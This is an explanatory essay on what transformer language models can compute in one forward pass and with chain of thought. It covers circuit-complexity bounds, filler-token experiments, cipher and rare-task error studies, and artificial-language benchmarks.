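Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted these steps for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. They split every operation into simple ones with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers then takes two steps (adding two pairs at the same time, then adding their sums), and adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. The longest chain of steps between the prompt and the next token is at most 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and at most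 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the prompt raises that limit by only 20 steps. These figures are upper bounds because there may be a shorter way to compute the same function.

### Base64, long sums and five cups

Converting text to Base64 needs very little serial depth because each group of three characters can be converted independently of the others. A wide enough network can therefore convert 44 groups in the time it takes to convert one.

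Adding long numbers looks more serial, because children learn to carry from right to left. In 4,738 + 5,264, the carry from the units column causes a carry in every column to its left.

| Place | Digits | Sum | What happens to carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 4 | 12 | Starts one |
| Tens | 3 + 6 | 9 | Passes one on |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 9 | Passes one on |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 9 | Passes one on |

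When two numbers are added, a place whose digits add up to 10 or more always starts a carry, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never passes one on. So a place receives a carry exactly when some place to its right starts one and the digits in every place between them add up to 9. This can be checked for all places at the same time, so if one step can use many digits at once, the number of steps doesn't grow with the length of the numbers.

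Someone following five cups through a list of 1,000 shuffles, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last one to the front", takes 1,000 steps, each starting from the result of the last. A network could instead combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, because two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, and five cups allow only 120 different ones. This leaves 500 shuffles, then 250, and so on, until only one remains after ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but much more slowly. For up to four cups, mathematicians know methods that take a fixed number of steps however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the claim that no such method exists for five cups as a widely held conjecture.

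### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need, makes this precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that take in zeros and ones and each put out a zero or a one. A threshold gate puts out a one if at least a certain number of its inputs are ones. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if, for every input length *n*, there is a circuit $C_n$ of threshold gates that solves it and satisfies

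$$\text{depth}(C_n) \le d, \qquad \text{size}(C_n) \le n^c$$

where *d* and *c* are constants that don't depend on *n*. In words, the circuit may get much wider as the input grows, but never deeper. A simple program must also be able to draw up the circuits for all lengths.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that any problem a transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide in one forward pass is in TC0. They assume that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position in the text but too few to store the whole text. The result follows because a threshold circuit of fixed depth can imitate each layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits produces a circuit that still has fixed depth.

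Base64 and addition are both in TC0. So is multiplication, because a circuit can compute all the products of digits at once, and threshold gates can add many numbers in a fixed number of steps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why small models have trouble with the middle digits of a product.

Researchers have only conjectured that other problems lie outside TC0. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length). Hardly anyone in the field believes that it does, but Merrill and Sabharwal are still assuming that the classes differ when they say that transformers cannot solve linear equations exactly, or plan, in one pass.

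Transformers of fixed depth and finite-state machines can probably each do something the other can't. A finite-state machine is a very simple device that reads a text once with a fixed amount of memory. It can follow the five cups for every length of text, which a transformer of fixed depth probably can't. But a transformer can tell whether a text contains more a's than b's by averaging over all its positions, and no finite-state machine can do that for every length. Some accounts nevertheless go further than the theorem and rank the transformer lower. For example, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) describes transformers of fixed depth as less powerful than finite-state machines.

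The bound also concerns only what happens as inputs grow without limit, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. If the conjecture holds, no single network can follow lists of shuffles of every length in one pass. But a thousand shuffles need only ten rounds of combining, and GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the theorem does not rule out a network of that size following a thousand shuffles in one pass. For a real model with a real prompt, it is more useful to ask how many layers a task takes.

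### A rough estimate for SHA-256

SHA-256, a standard hash function, cuts a text into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a 256-bit internal state in 64 successive rounds. No one knows a short form for two rounds combined, whereas two shuffles of five cups combine into another of the same 120 shuffles. The only known way to get the result of the second round is to carry out the first.

Each round consists of some simple operations on bits and then the addition of several numbers. If a carefully built transformer needed two to four layers per round, one block of 64 rounds would take 128 to 256 layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the deepest open-weight models, has 126, so on this estimate neither could compute the hash of a new text in a single pass. A text of ten blocks would need ten times as many layers, because each block starts from the state that the previous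 one left.

This is an estimate, because the figure of two to four layers is a guess and no one has proved that 64 rounds can't be compressed. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count of simple steps, the largest Gemma 3 model has 11,662, well above the roughly 1,300 that a block takes if each round takes about 20. But the network can't use all of those steps for the hash, since many of them go into adding up thousands of products within each layer. Even a network with enough layers would probably not learn the function from examples, because carrying out only the first half of the rounds predicts the hash no better than guessing.

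### Why writing steps down helps

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, which the next pass can build on. In GPT-3, a choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most 16 bits, whereas the vector used to make that choice has 12,288 numbers. The model therefore has to write out its intermediate results in small pieces.

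The model can write down the order of the cups after every shuffle, so each step involves only one shuffle. More generally, Li and colleagues say that without a chain of thought, the network's depth limits the number of serial computations a model can do, and that writing *T* steps raises this limit to *T*.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) compares transformers that answer mathematical and decision problems directly with transformers that write out a solution. It shows that a chain of thought lets transformers do a certain kind of modular arithmetic that they probably can't do without one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. The table combines results from both papers with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's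 survey.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the five cups, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can |

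A very short chain of thought adds little because there are few possible chains. If it has only about log *n* tokens, the number of possible chains is just a power of *n*, so a wide circuit can try them all in parallel.

The results about what longer chains make possible are proved by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes down each of the machine's moves and looks back through its own text to find what the machine last wrote at a given place. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered transformer design. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

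Le and colleagues proved that more steps really do add power, without relying on any conjecture. If CoT(*r*(*n*)) stands for the problems that transformers can solve in about *r*(*n*) written steps, then for any reasonable *r*(*n*) of at least *n* and any ε above zero,

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

So some problems can be solved in about $n^{1.01}$ steps but not in about *n*. Earlier work on Turing machines already implied a gap between *r*(*n*) and its ninth power. If going from *n* to $n^{1.01}$ steps made no new problems solvable, one could pad the inputs of a harder problem with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input length. This would show that going from $n^{1.01}$ to $n^{1.02}$ makes no new problems solvable either, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the known gap. The theorem doesn't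 give a practical example of a problem that falls between two levels.

Other designs can have more serial depth between readable tokens. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from token to token, serial depth grows with the length of the text. Google's DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text in up to 48 passes, though it usually needs 12 to 16. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its serial depth is roughly 48 times that of a comparable ordinary model if its intermediate drafts count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them. For a standard transformer, serial depth stays proportional to the number of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also concludes.

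### Dots instead of steps

A chain of thought gives a model both intermediate results to build on and more tokens, and therefore more vectors to compute with. Researchers can separate these two effects by replacing the chain with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Because the dots are the same for every question, they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

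*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that width alone can be enough. A small four-layer transformer was trained to say whether a list contains three entries whose digits in each column add up to a multiple of 10. The entries 15, 75 and 20 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both make 10. Twelve entries form 220 triples, which is a lot to check in a few layers. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy when the list was followed by a row of dots before the answer, while models without dots failed even after five times as much training. The model can use each dot to check whether one pair of entries has a matching third, and then use the final token to check whether any dot found a match.

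The model had to learn this from examples in which the written steps were independent of each other. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on more natural solutions, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, it did not learn to use the dots. Dots are also limited in theory. If the number of dots is any fixed power of *n*, the transformer is still in TC0, so they probably can't help with arbitrarily long lists of shuffles. But *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, with enough dots, transformers of limited precision can solve every problem in TC0.

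Filler tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, but they do help some newer models, without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models by putting dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with an amount of filler that helped.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
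|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give the last letter of a name the model must first recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, because the vectors computed at those positions can't depend on the question. Qwen 3 480B, despite its size, improved only slightly on the letters and not at all on the additions.

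Brauer and colleagues also examined the vectors above the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first number appeared above the early dots, the second above later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. When the researchers copied the vectors above the dots from a run on one question into a run on a second, the first question's answer rose sharply in the model's ranking, though the model gave that answer in at most 13 per cent of cases on any task. In the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. This fits the theory, because the dots gave the model more room to carry out the same short chain of steps.

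Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had found similar gains in commercial models. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts from 18 to 34 per cent, and repeating the question worked about as well. A model that answers after a row of dots is still unaided, because the dots contain no written results, but it has done more computation than a model that answers at once. Test scores can therefore depend on how much irrelevant text comes between the question and the answer.

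### Universal computers with random parameters

A proof from January 2026 seems to remove all these limits. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) showed that language models can run any program, even before training, when their parameters are random.

They started with a very small universal Turing machine, one that can imitate every other Turing machine, and translated it into 1,857 rules for rewriting a string of symbols. Each rule matches two symbols at the front of the string and specifies one or two symbols to add at the end. Anyone who applies the rules repeatedly can run any program, given enough time and unlimited room for the string to grow. A model that replies correctly in all 1,857 cases can therefore do the same, provided that ordinary software keeps showing it the next two symbols.

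Llama 4 passed this test with a prompt found by an automated search. For the random networks, Lewandowski and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and trained two other networks, one to translate the symbols into inputs and one to translate the outputs back into symbols. When a random network was large enough, this training produced translations that made all the replies correct.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a model run in a loop. The growing string provides the memory and the software provides the repetition, so the model only has to work as a lookup table. A printed list of the 1,857 rules would be a universal computer in the same sense if a clerk kept applying them. The random networks also need the trained translators to reply correctly, and they would answer an ordinary question with gibberish.

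Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the reasoning failures reported for trained models show only that nobody has found the right prompt, not that the models have inherent computational limits. That may be true of a model that can write without limit. But the conclusion doesn't help predict what a model does with a normal prompt, when it isn't following those rules, and the TC0 bound still applies to an answer given in a single forward pass.

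### Answers in the first word

The theorems describe what some set of parameters could do. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) measures what actual models do in one step by having them answer through their choice of language. In a typical item, the model must answer an unrelated question in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is less. The language of the first word shows the model's answer to the comparison, so the model can't work it out in writing first. The benchmark has 4,000 items on arithmetic, causes, logic, morals, social situations, space, time and idioms, and Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models that don't reason before they reply.

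GPT-4.5 got 74.7 per cent right, Grok-2 67.2 and Llama 3.1 405B 65.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 21.7 and Llama 4 Scout 11.5. All of these models are old.

In the main version, the correct language was never English, so a model that always switched languages would have scored 100 per cent without solving anything. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran 800 items in reverse, with English as the correct choice, and the models averaged 86.5 per cent. They think this suggests that shortcuts are not a major factor, but models tend to answer English prompts in English anyway, which weakens the evidence. Still, if a model ignored the condition, its scores on the two versions would add up to about 100. Thirteen of the models average about 50 per cent on the main version, and adding 86.5 brings the total well over 100, so as a group they must have used the condition.

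It is harder to say how much calculation this took. In many items the model only had to recognise which of two statements sounded true. In an extra test with increasingly large sums, GPT-4.5 still averaged 95.4 per cent, but the false results were about 20 per cent off, so a rough estimate was enough to reject them. Hagendorff and Fabi say that they can't reliably determine when a model falls back on heuristics. The benchmark shows that models can act on a condition before they write a word, but it is poor evidence that they can also do several steps of exact reasoning.

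### Does the model know where its reasoning is going?

A model that writes out its steps could already have reached the answer before it began writing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this with a probe called Tele-Lens. At each token of a chain of thought, they used it to try to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the whole chain from the network's vectors. They tested the open-weight Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 12 kinds of task, after training the smaller model on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

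In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. Both models solved it by counting in writing. The table shows the probability the probe gave the correct answer as the models reached the end, where 0.5 is chance.

| The model has just counted | Smaller trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
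| The second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| The last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so a model that processed even one digit ahead could have computed the answer earlier, but the probe showed no sign of this. The probe could also predict the wording only a short way ahead. For the smaller model, its top five predictions usually included the right token for each of the next two positions, and accuracy fell for later tokens.

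On questions of common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe often picked up a hint of the answer in the first few tokens. The hint was less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply at once, so Xu and colleagues regard it as a vague impression rather than a finished plan. A probe can miss information that the network stores in another form, and Claude's early choice of rhymes shows that models sometimes prepare a word several tokens ahead. But a rhyme is a single choice that the model can make in one pass, while counting requires it to go through every digit.

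Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was close to guessing on Parity. Xu and colleagues connect this with the theoretical limits of transformers, but Parity lies in TC0. Threshold gates can count all the matching digits at once and then check whether the total is odd, so a fixed-depth network could solve the task at every input length. Training evidently didn't produce one that does. Poor results without written steps therefore don't prove that a task exceeds what the architecture can do in one pass.

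If a model hardly looks ahead, a long written calculation depends on getting each step right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how well models carry out steps, separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a list that assigns a number to each of many words, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, even where smaller ones made hardly any mistakes on a single step. Models also became more likely to make mistakes once the text included their own earlier ones, although models that reason before each reply largely avoided this.

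The number of steps can also be a practical obstacle. A model that wrote out SHA-256 would need 64 characters for the internal state after each round, or 4,096 characters for a single block, not counting the additions in between. One wrong character in any of these states would almost certainly make the final hash wrong.

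## What do the errors show?

Someone who decodes a Caesar cipher by moving each letter back along the alphabet does the same work whether the message is a newspaper sentence or a jumble of words, so her mistakes shouldn't depend on how likely the message is. But a language model's training rewards it for favouring likely words. Whether it makes more mistakes on unlikely messages is therefore evidence about its method, even when nobody can look inside it.

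McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, turned this into predictions ("autoregression" means next-token prediction). They argued that a system keeps traces of the problem it developed to solve, much as people get back pain because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. Among tasks with exactly one right answer, they expected models to do better on those that are common in web text than on equally simple ones that are rare. They also expected models to do better when the right answer is probable text, and sometimes when the question is. They claimed only that the rare or improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't do them.

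### Likely and unlikely messages

Their main test used rot-13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, which people on web forums use to hide puzzle solutions. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 had to decode the sentences from rot-13 and answer directly. It got 51 per cent of the news sentences exactly right, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

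Other tasks showed the same effect. The table gives GPT-4's exact-match accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97 | 53 |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |

Numbers also have a probability in this sense, because some occur more often in text than others. When GPT-4 counted the letters or words in a list, its accuracy depended more on how common the right number is on the web than on how large it is. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. This may explain part of the poor counting described earlier, because a network with only an approximate count must still output one number, and a round number is usually the most likely.

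The researchers also changed single words in the news sentences. For example, they changed a bridge "of their own" to "of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". On the changed sentences, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

### Could a noisy procedure make the same mistakes?

A model that really does work through the letters could still write "own". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decoded text given the cipher text is

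$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate fits the letters of the cipher, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of English. If a model converted letters perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every candidate except the correct one, so the second would make no difference.

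Now suppose that the conversion is slightly unreliable. In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so only the last letter tells them apart. Say that the network's reading of this letter favours "owl" by 1,000 to 1, but that "own" is 100,000 times as likely after "a bridge of their". (Both figures are invented.) The odds are then

$$\frac{P(\text{owl})}{P(\text{own})} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{100}$$

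and the model writes "own", although it read the letter correctly. With messages that people type by hand, this would usually be the better choice, since "owl" is probably a slip.

McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction from the same formula, but they did not claim that models compute the two factors separately. So the gap between 51 and 13 per cent shows that GPT-4's decoding was uncertain, but GPT-4 may still have had a method. The 13 per cent is also hard to explain as recall, because the shuffled sentences were new. GPT-4 might have memorised the encoded forms of common words, but not whole encoded sentences.

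*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* takes GPT-4o's errors as a sign that it had memorised how particular words look in the cipher. When asked for only the answer, with a shift of 3, GPT-4o got 64 per cent of texts right when they consisted of English words and 10 per cent when they consisted of nonsense words. But counting only perfect answers exaggerates the gap, since the error rates per character were 12 and 31 per cent. GPT-4o also got the first letter right almost as often in nonsense words (84 per cent) as in English ones (87 per cent). The gap was wider by the third letter, at 52 per cent for nonsense words and 65 per cent for English ones. If GPT-4o were mostly recalling whole words, English words should have had a clear advantage from the first letter. These figures fit better with a noisy conversion that gets more help from context as the word goes on.

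Names also test this idea, because they are hard to guess from context. In *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of decryption problems, all the models often got names wrong in two of the ciphers: Vigenère, which changes the shift from letter to letter, and one that swaps pairs of characters.

### One string under two shifts

The noisy-procedure explanation works less well for rare ciphers. The table shows "Stay" encoded with shifts of 13 and 10, with the alphabet numbered from 0 and 26 subtracted from any sum above 25.

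| Letter | Number | Plus 13 | Rot-13 | Plus 10 | Rot-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 18 | 31 → 5 | F | 28 → 2 | C |
| t | 19 | 32 → 6 | g | 29 → 3 | d |
| a | 0 | 13 | n | 10 | k |
| y | 24 | 37 → 11 | l | 34 → 8 | i |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" with a shift of 13 and "Cdki robo!" with a shift of 10, and anyone who can do the first can do the second. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts with the same 100 news sentences, each time telling the model the shift and showing it an example. GPT-4 got at least half of the sentences right with a shift of 1, 3 or 13, but fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. Its accuracy was 82 per cent for a shift of 1, 2 per cent for a shift of 2, and 76 per cent for a shift of 3.

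These three shifts are also the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and forums use 13. GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web pages the researchers sampled. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

With a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers had little to do with the encoded sentences. Correcting an answer took 68 single-character changes on average, compared with about three for rot-13. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another as a variation on the quick brown fox. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model got almost no evidence from the letters, so it wrote text with a high prior probability.

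Since the sentences were the same for every shift, their probability as English can't explain why one shift worked and the next didn't. If GPT-4 had a single procedure that took the size of the shift as an input, a shift of 2 should have been about as easy as 1 or 3. So when GPT-4 answered directly, it had no general procedure for Caesar ciphers. At most, it had learned a separate skill for each of the three common shifts, and each skill may have worked, with some errors, on any text.

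Several other pairs of tasks, also from *Embers of Autoregression*, point the same way. GPT-4's scores are again in per cent.

| Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32 |

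The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 did better when the prompt mentioned this, although the calculation was the same. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending order.

### Are tokens to blame?

Another possible explanation is that an encoded sentence breaks into odd tokens, and a model that can spell common words may not be able to spell these fragments. To test this, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 spell 1,000 words, each a single token, and it got 99.9 per cent right. But the test covered only ordinary words and didn't include the fragments of a cipher text.

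The sorting results are better evidence against the explanation. Alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order involve the same words, and therefore much the same tokens, yet the scores were 80 and 32 per cent respectively. It is also hard to see why a shift of 2 would produce much worse fragments than shifts of 1 and 3.

Tokens probably do affect some of the other results. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly in 46 per cent of cases when the problem used digits, 39 per cent when it used lowercase words, and 17 per cent when the words had alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". McCoy and colleagues see this as sensitivity to wording. But alternating capitals also break familiar words into many small tokens, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

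### How reasoning models changed the picture

All these GPT-4 figures come from a version released in June 2023. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored much higher than GPT-4 on the cipher test but still did better on probable sentences, decoding 92 per cent of the most probable and 47 per cent of the least probable.

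The difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. o1-preview joined first letters correctly 100 per cent of the time and second letters 99.9 per cent. A test that a model almost always passes can't show which version is harder for it, so the researchers made two of the tasks more difficult. When the model had to sort words that all began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it had to decode less probable sentences, a shift of 13 was easier than a shift of 12. Even when o1-preview scored equally well on both versions of a task, it sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one.

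o1-preview writes a hidden chain of thought, so these results are not unaided. That may be why it did so much better on rare tasks, since it could work out a shift of 12 letter by letter instead of relying on a practised skill. McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why probability still matters. The model may tend towards likely text as it writes its reasoning, and when it selects among several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that ends in a plausible sentence.

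*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used shift ciphers to separate the effect of the amount of work from the effect of memory. The number of intermediate steps varies with the shift, but in a different pattern from how common the shift is on the web. The study found that probability and memorisation affected written reasoning, but also found hallmarks of true reasoning, a result described in its subtitle as "noisy reasoning".

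Some errors of later models look like simple slips. In February 2025, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reported asking DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The right answer is "udnler coptzh". R1 failed in all five attempts. Four times it put two neighbouring letters in the wrong order, as in "copthz", and once it got a single letter wrong. Its written working could be correct even when the final answer was wrong. No version of the answer is English, so a preference for likely sentences can't be the cause. The errors may come from copying a string of letters that doesn't match the model's tokens, though one string is very little evidence.

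Longer strings show how such slips add up. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted every letter of a string by one, in alphabets of 4, 9, 13 or 26 letters. With four letters, D goes back to A, so "ADBAA" becomes "BACBB". The study compares the share of perfect answers with curves such as

$$e^{-aN - bN^2}$$

where *N* is the length of the string. If *b* is zero, every letter carries the same small risk of error. If *b* is positive, the risk per letter grows with the length of the string. Such a model suits a procedure that usually works and sometimes slips, as with the random strings in Base64Bench.

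GPT-4 and o1-preview are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model from 2026 decodes an unusual shift. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that probability affects their answers when a task is hard enough for them to make mistakes.

### Changed rules

Researchers can also make a familiar task unfamiliar by changing one of its rules. In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 26 is 41. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, 5 + 6 makes one nine and two ones, so the answer is 42. The method is the same in both bases, but nearly every worked example on the web uses base 10.

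Wu and colleagues made changes of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which appeared at about the same time as *Embers of Autoregression*. For example, they had models predict what a Python program would do if Python numbered list items from one instead of zero. McCoy and colleagues say that the models reliably did worse under the changed rules. They see this as a special case of their own finding, because the usual rule is the one that texts illustrate most often.

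People would also find base 9 harder than base 10, just as the student who practised recalling digits was no better than average at recalling letters. They also correct unlikely sentences without noticing. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi showed in 2013 that readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often think the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect people decoding the sentence about the owl to make the same mistake as GPT-4.

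Errors on unfamiliar or improbable material therefore don't by themselves set models apart from people. We don't know how far the resemblance goes, because McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on any of their tasks. They suspect that people are much less sensitive to probability, since someone who understands one shift can apply the same method to the rest. That person would probably take longer over an unusual shift rather than give Hamlet's soliloquy as the answer. A model that answers directly can't slow down in this way, but o1-preview spent more tokens on the rarer shift and in that respect behaved more like a person.

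### Languages that nobody has seen

Base 9 and rare ciphers still occur somewhere in the training data. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) wanted tasks that were very simple and new, so in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* they generated random finite-state machines with three states. Each machine reads strings of the letters a, b and c and accepts some of them. The accepted strings form an artificial language.

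In one of their two tasks, a 1 or a 0 after each letter shows whether the machine accepts the string so far, and the model has to supply the last of these labels. Take the language of all strings with an even number of a's. A sequence might run

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

and the next symbol should be 1, because the final "a" is the sixth. In the other task, the model sees 30 accepted strings and has to complete a new one so that the machine accepts it.

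Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-grams, which predict a symbol from what followed the same few symbols earlier. A 4-gram uses the last three symbols. In the example these are "a0a", which appeared once before, followed by 1, so the 4-gram correctly answers 1 without any information about even numbers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Predictor | Supply the last label | Complete a string |
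|---|---|---|
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Best language model | 88.7 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Trying every possible machine | 96.4 | 100.0 |

All the language models did worse than the 4-gram model on both tasks. Larger models were no better than small ones at supplying the label, a task where always giving a language's more common label scores 68.9 per cent. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the models' poor results, at least in the completion task, because putting commas between the letters to make the tokens uniform lowered the scores.

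Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. Their control experiments suggest a narrower conclusion. When the prompt explained how the languages work, GPT-5 gave the correct label 96.7 per cent of the time, about as often as the program that tried every machine. So GPT-5 could work with such rules once it knew what kind they were, and its difficulty was in finding that out. The explanation helped less with completing strings. GPT-5 reached 87.5 per cent when the prompt described the machine as a house with rooms and portals, still below the 4-gram, and only 66 per cent when it described the machine in technical terms.

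Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning on one language suggests what goes wrong. In this language, a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the machine accepts a string when its sum is divisible by three. Claude found that an "a" never changes the label and that a "b" or "c" after a label of 1 leads to a label of 0, but it never identified the sum rule in any of the 60 answers that the researchers read closely.

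The architecture isn't the obstacle either, because Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers trained on such languages learned new ones from examples better than n-gram models did. The results are also hard to reconcile with the view that language models merely look up which tokens tend to follow which, since a program that did that would have done better on these tasks.

### Explaining a rule and carrying it out

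Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that transformers can explain rules that they will never reliably execute. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger. Asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method perfectly and even used the same two numbers as an example, this time correctly. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and gives three causes:

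- A token's vector averages over all the contexts in which the token occurs, so a number has no stable mathematical meaning.
- Feedforward sublayers cannot carry out exact operations and can only approximate them by fitting patterns.
- Training treats explanations and calculations alike as text to predict, so nothing makes a model use its explanation when it calculates.

Zhang concludes that larger models, more data or better prompts will not remove the problem.

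Other studies have found a gap between explaining and doing. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4o could write a correct table of which letter stands for which in a Caesar cipher, but with a shift of 9 it got only 2 per cent of the texts right, even with the table available. Claude's description of how it adds 36 and 59 didn't match what the network did. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just got wrong, it rated each a 1 out of 10.

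The claim that exact multiplication is impossible is much weaker. A network of the type Zhang analyses computes a function made up of flat pieces, which can't equal *x* times *y* for all real numbers. But long multiplication only requires multiplying single digits, and a network can store all 100 of those products exactly. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic have learned to add and multiply almost without error, so the architecture does not rule out exact arithmetic.

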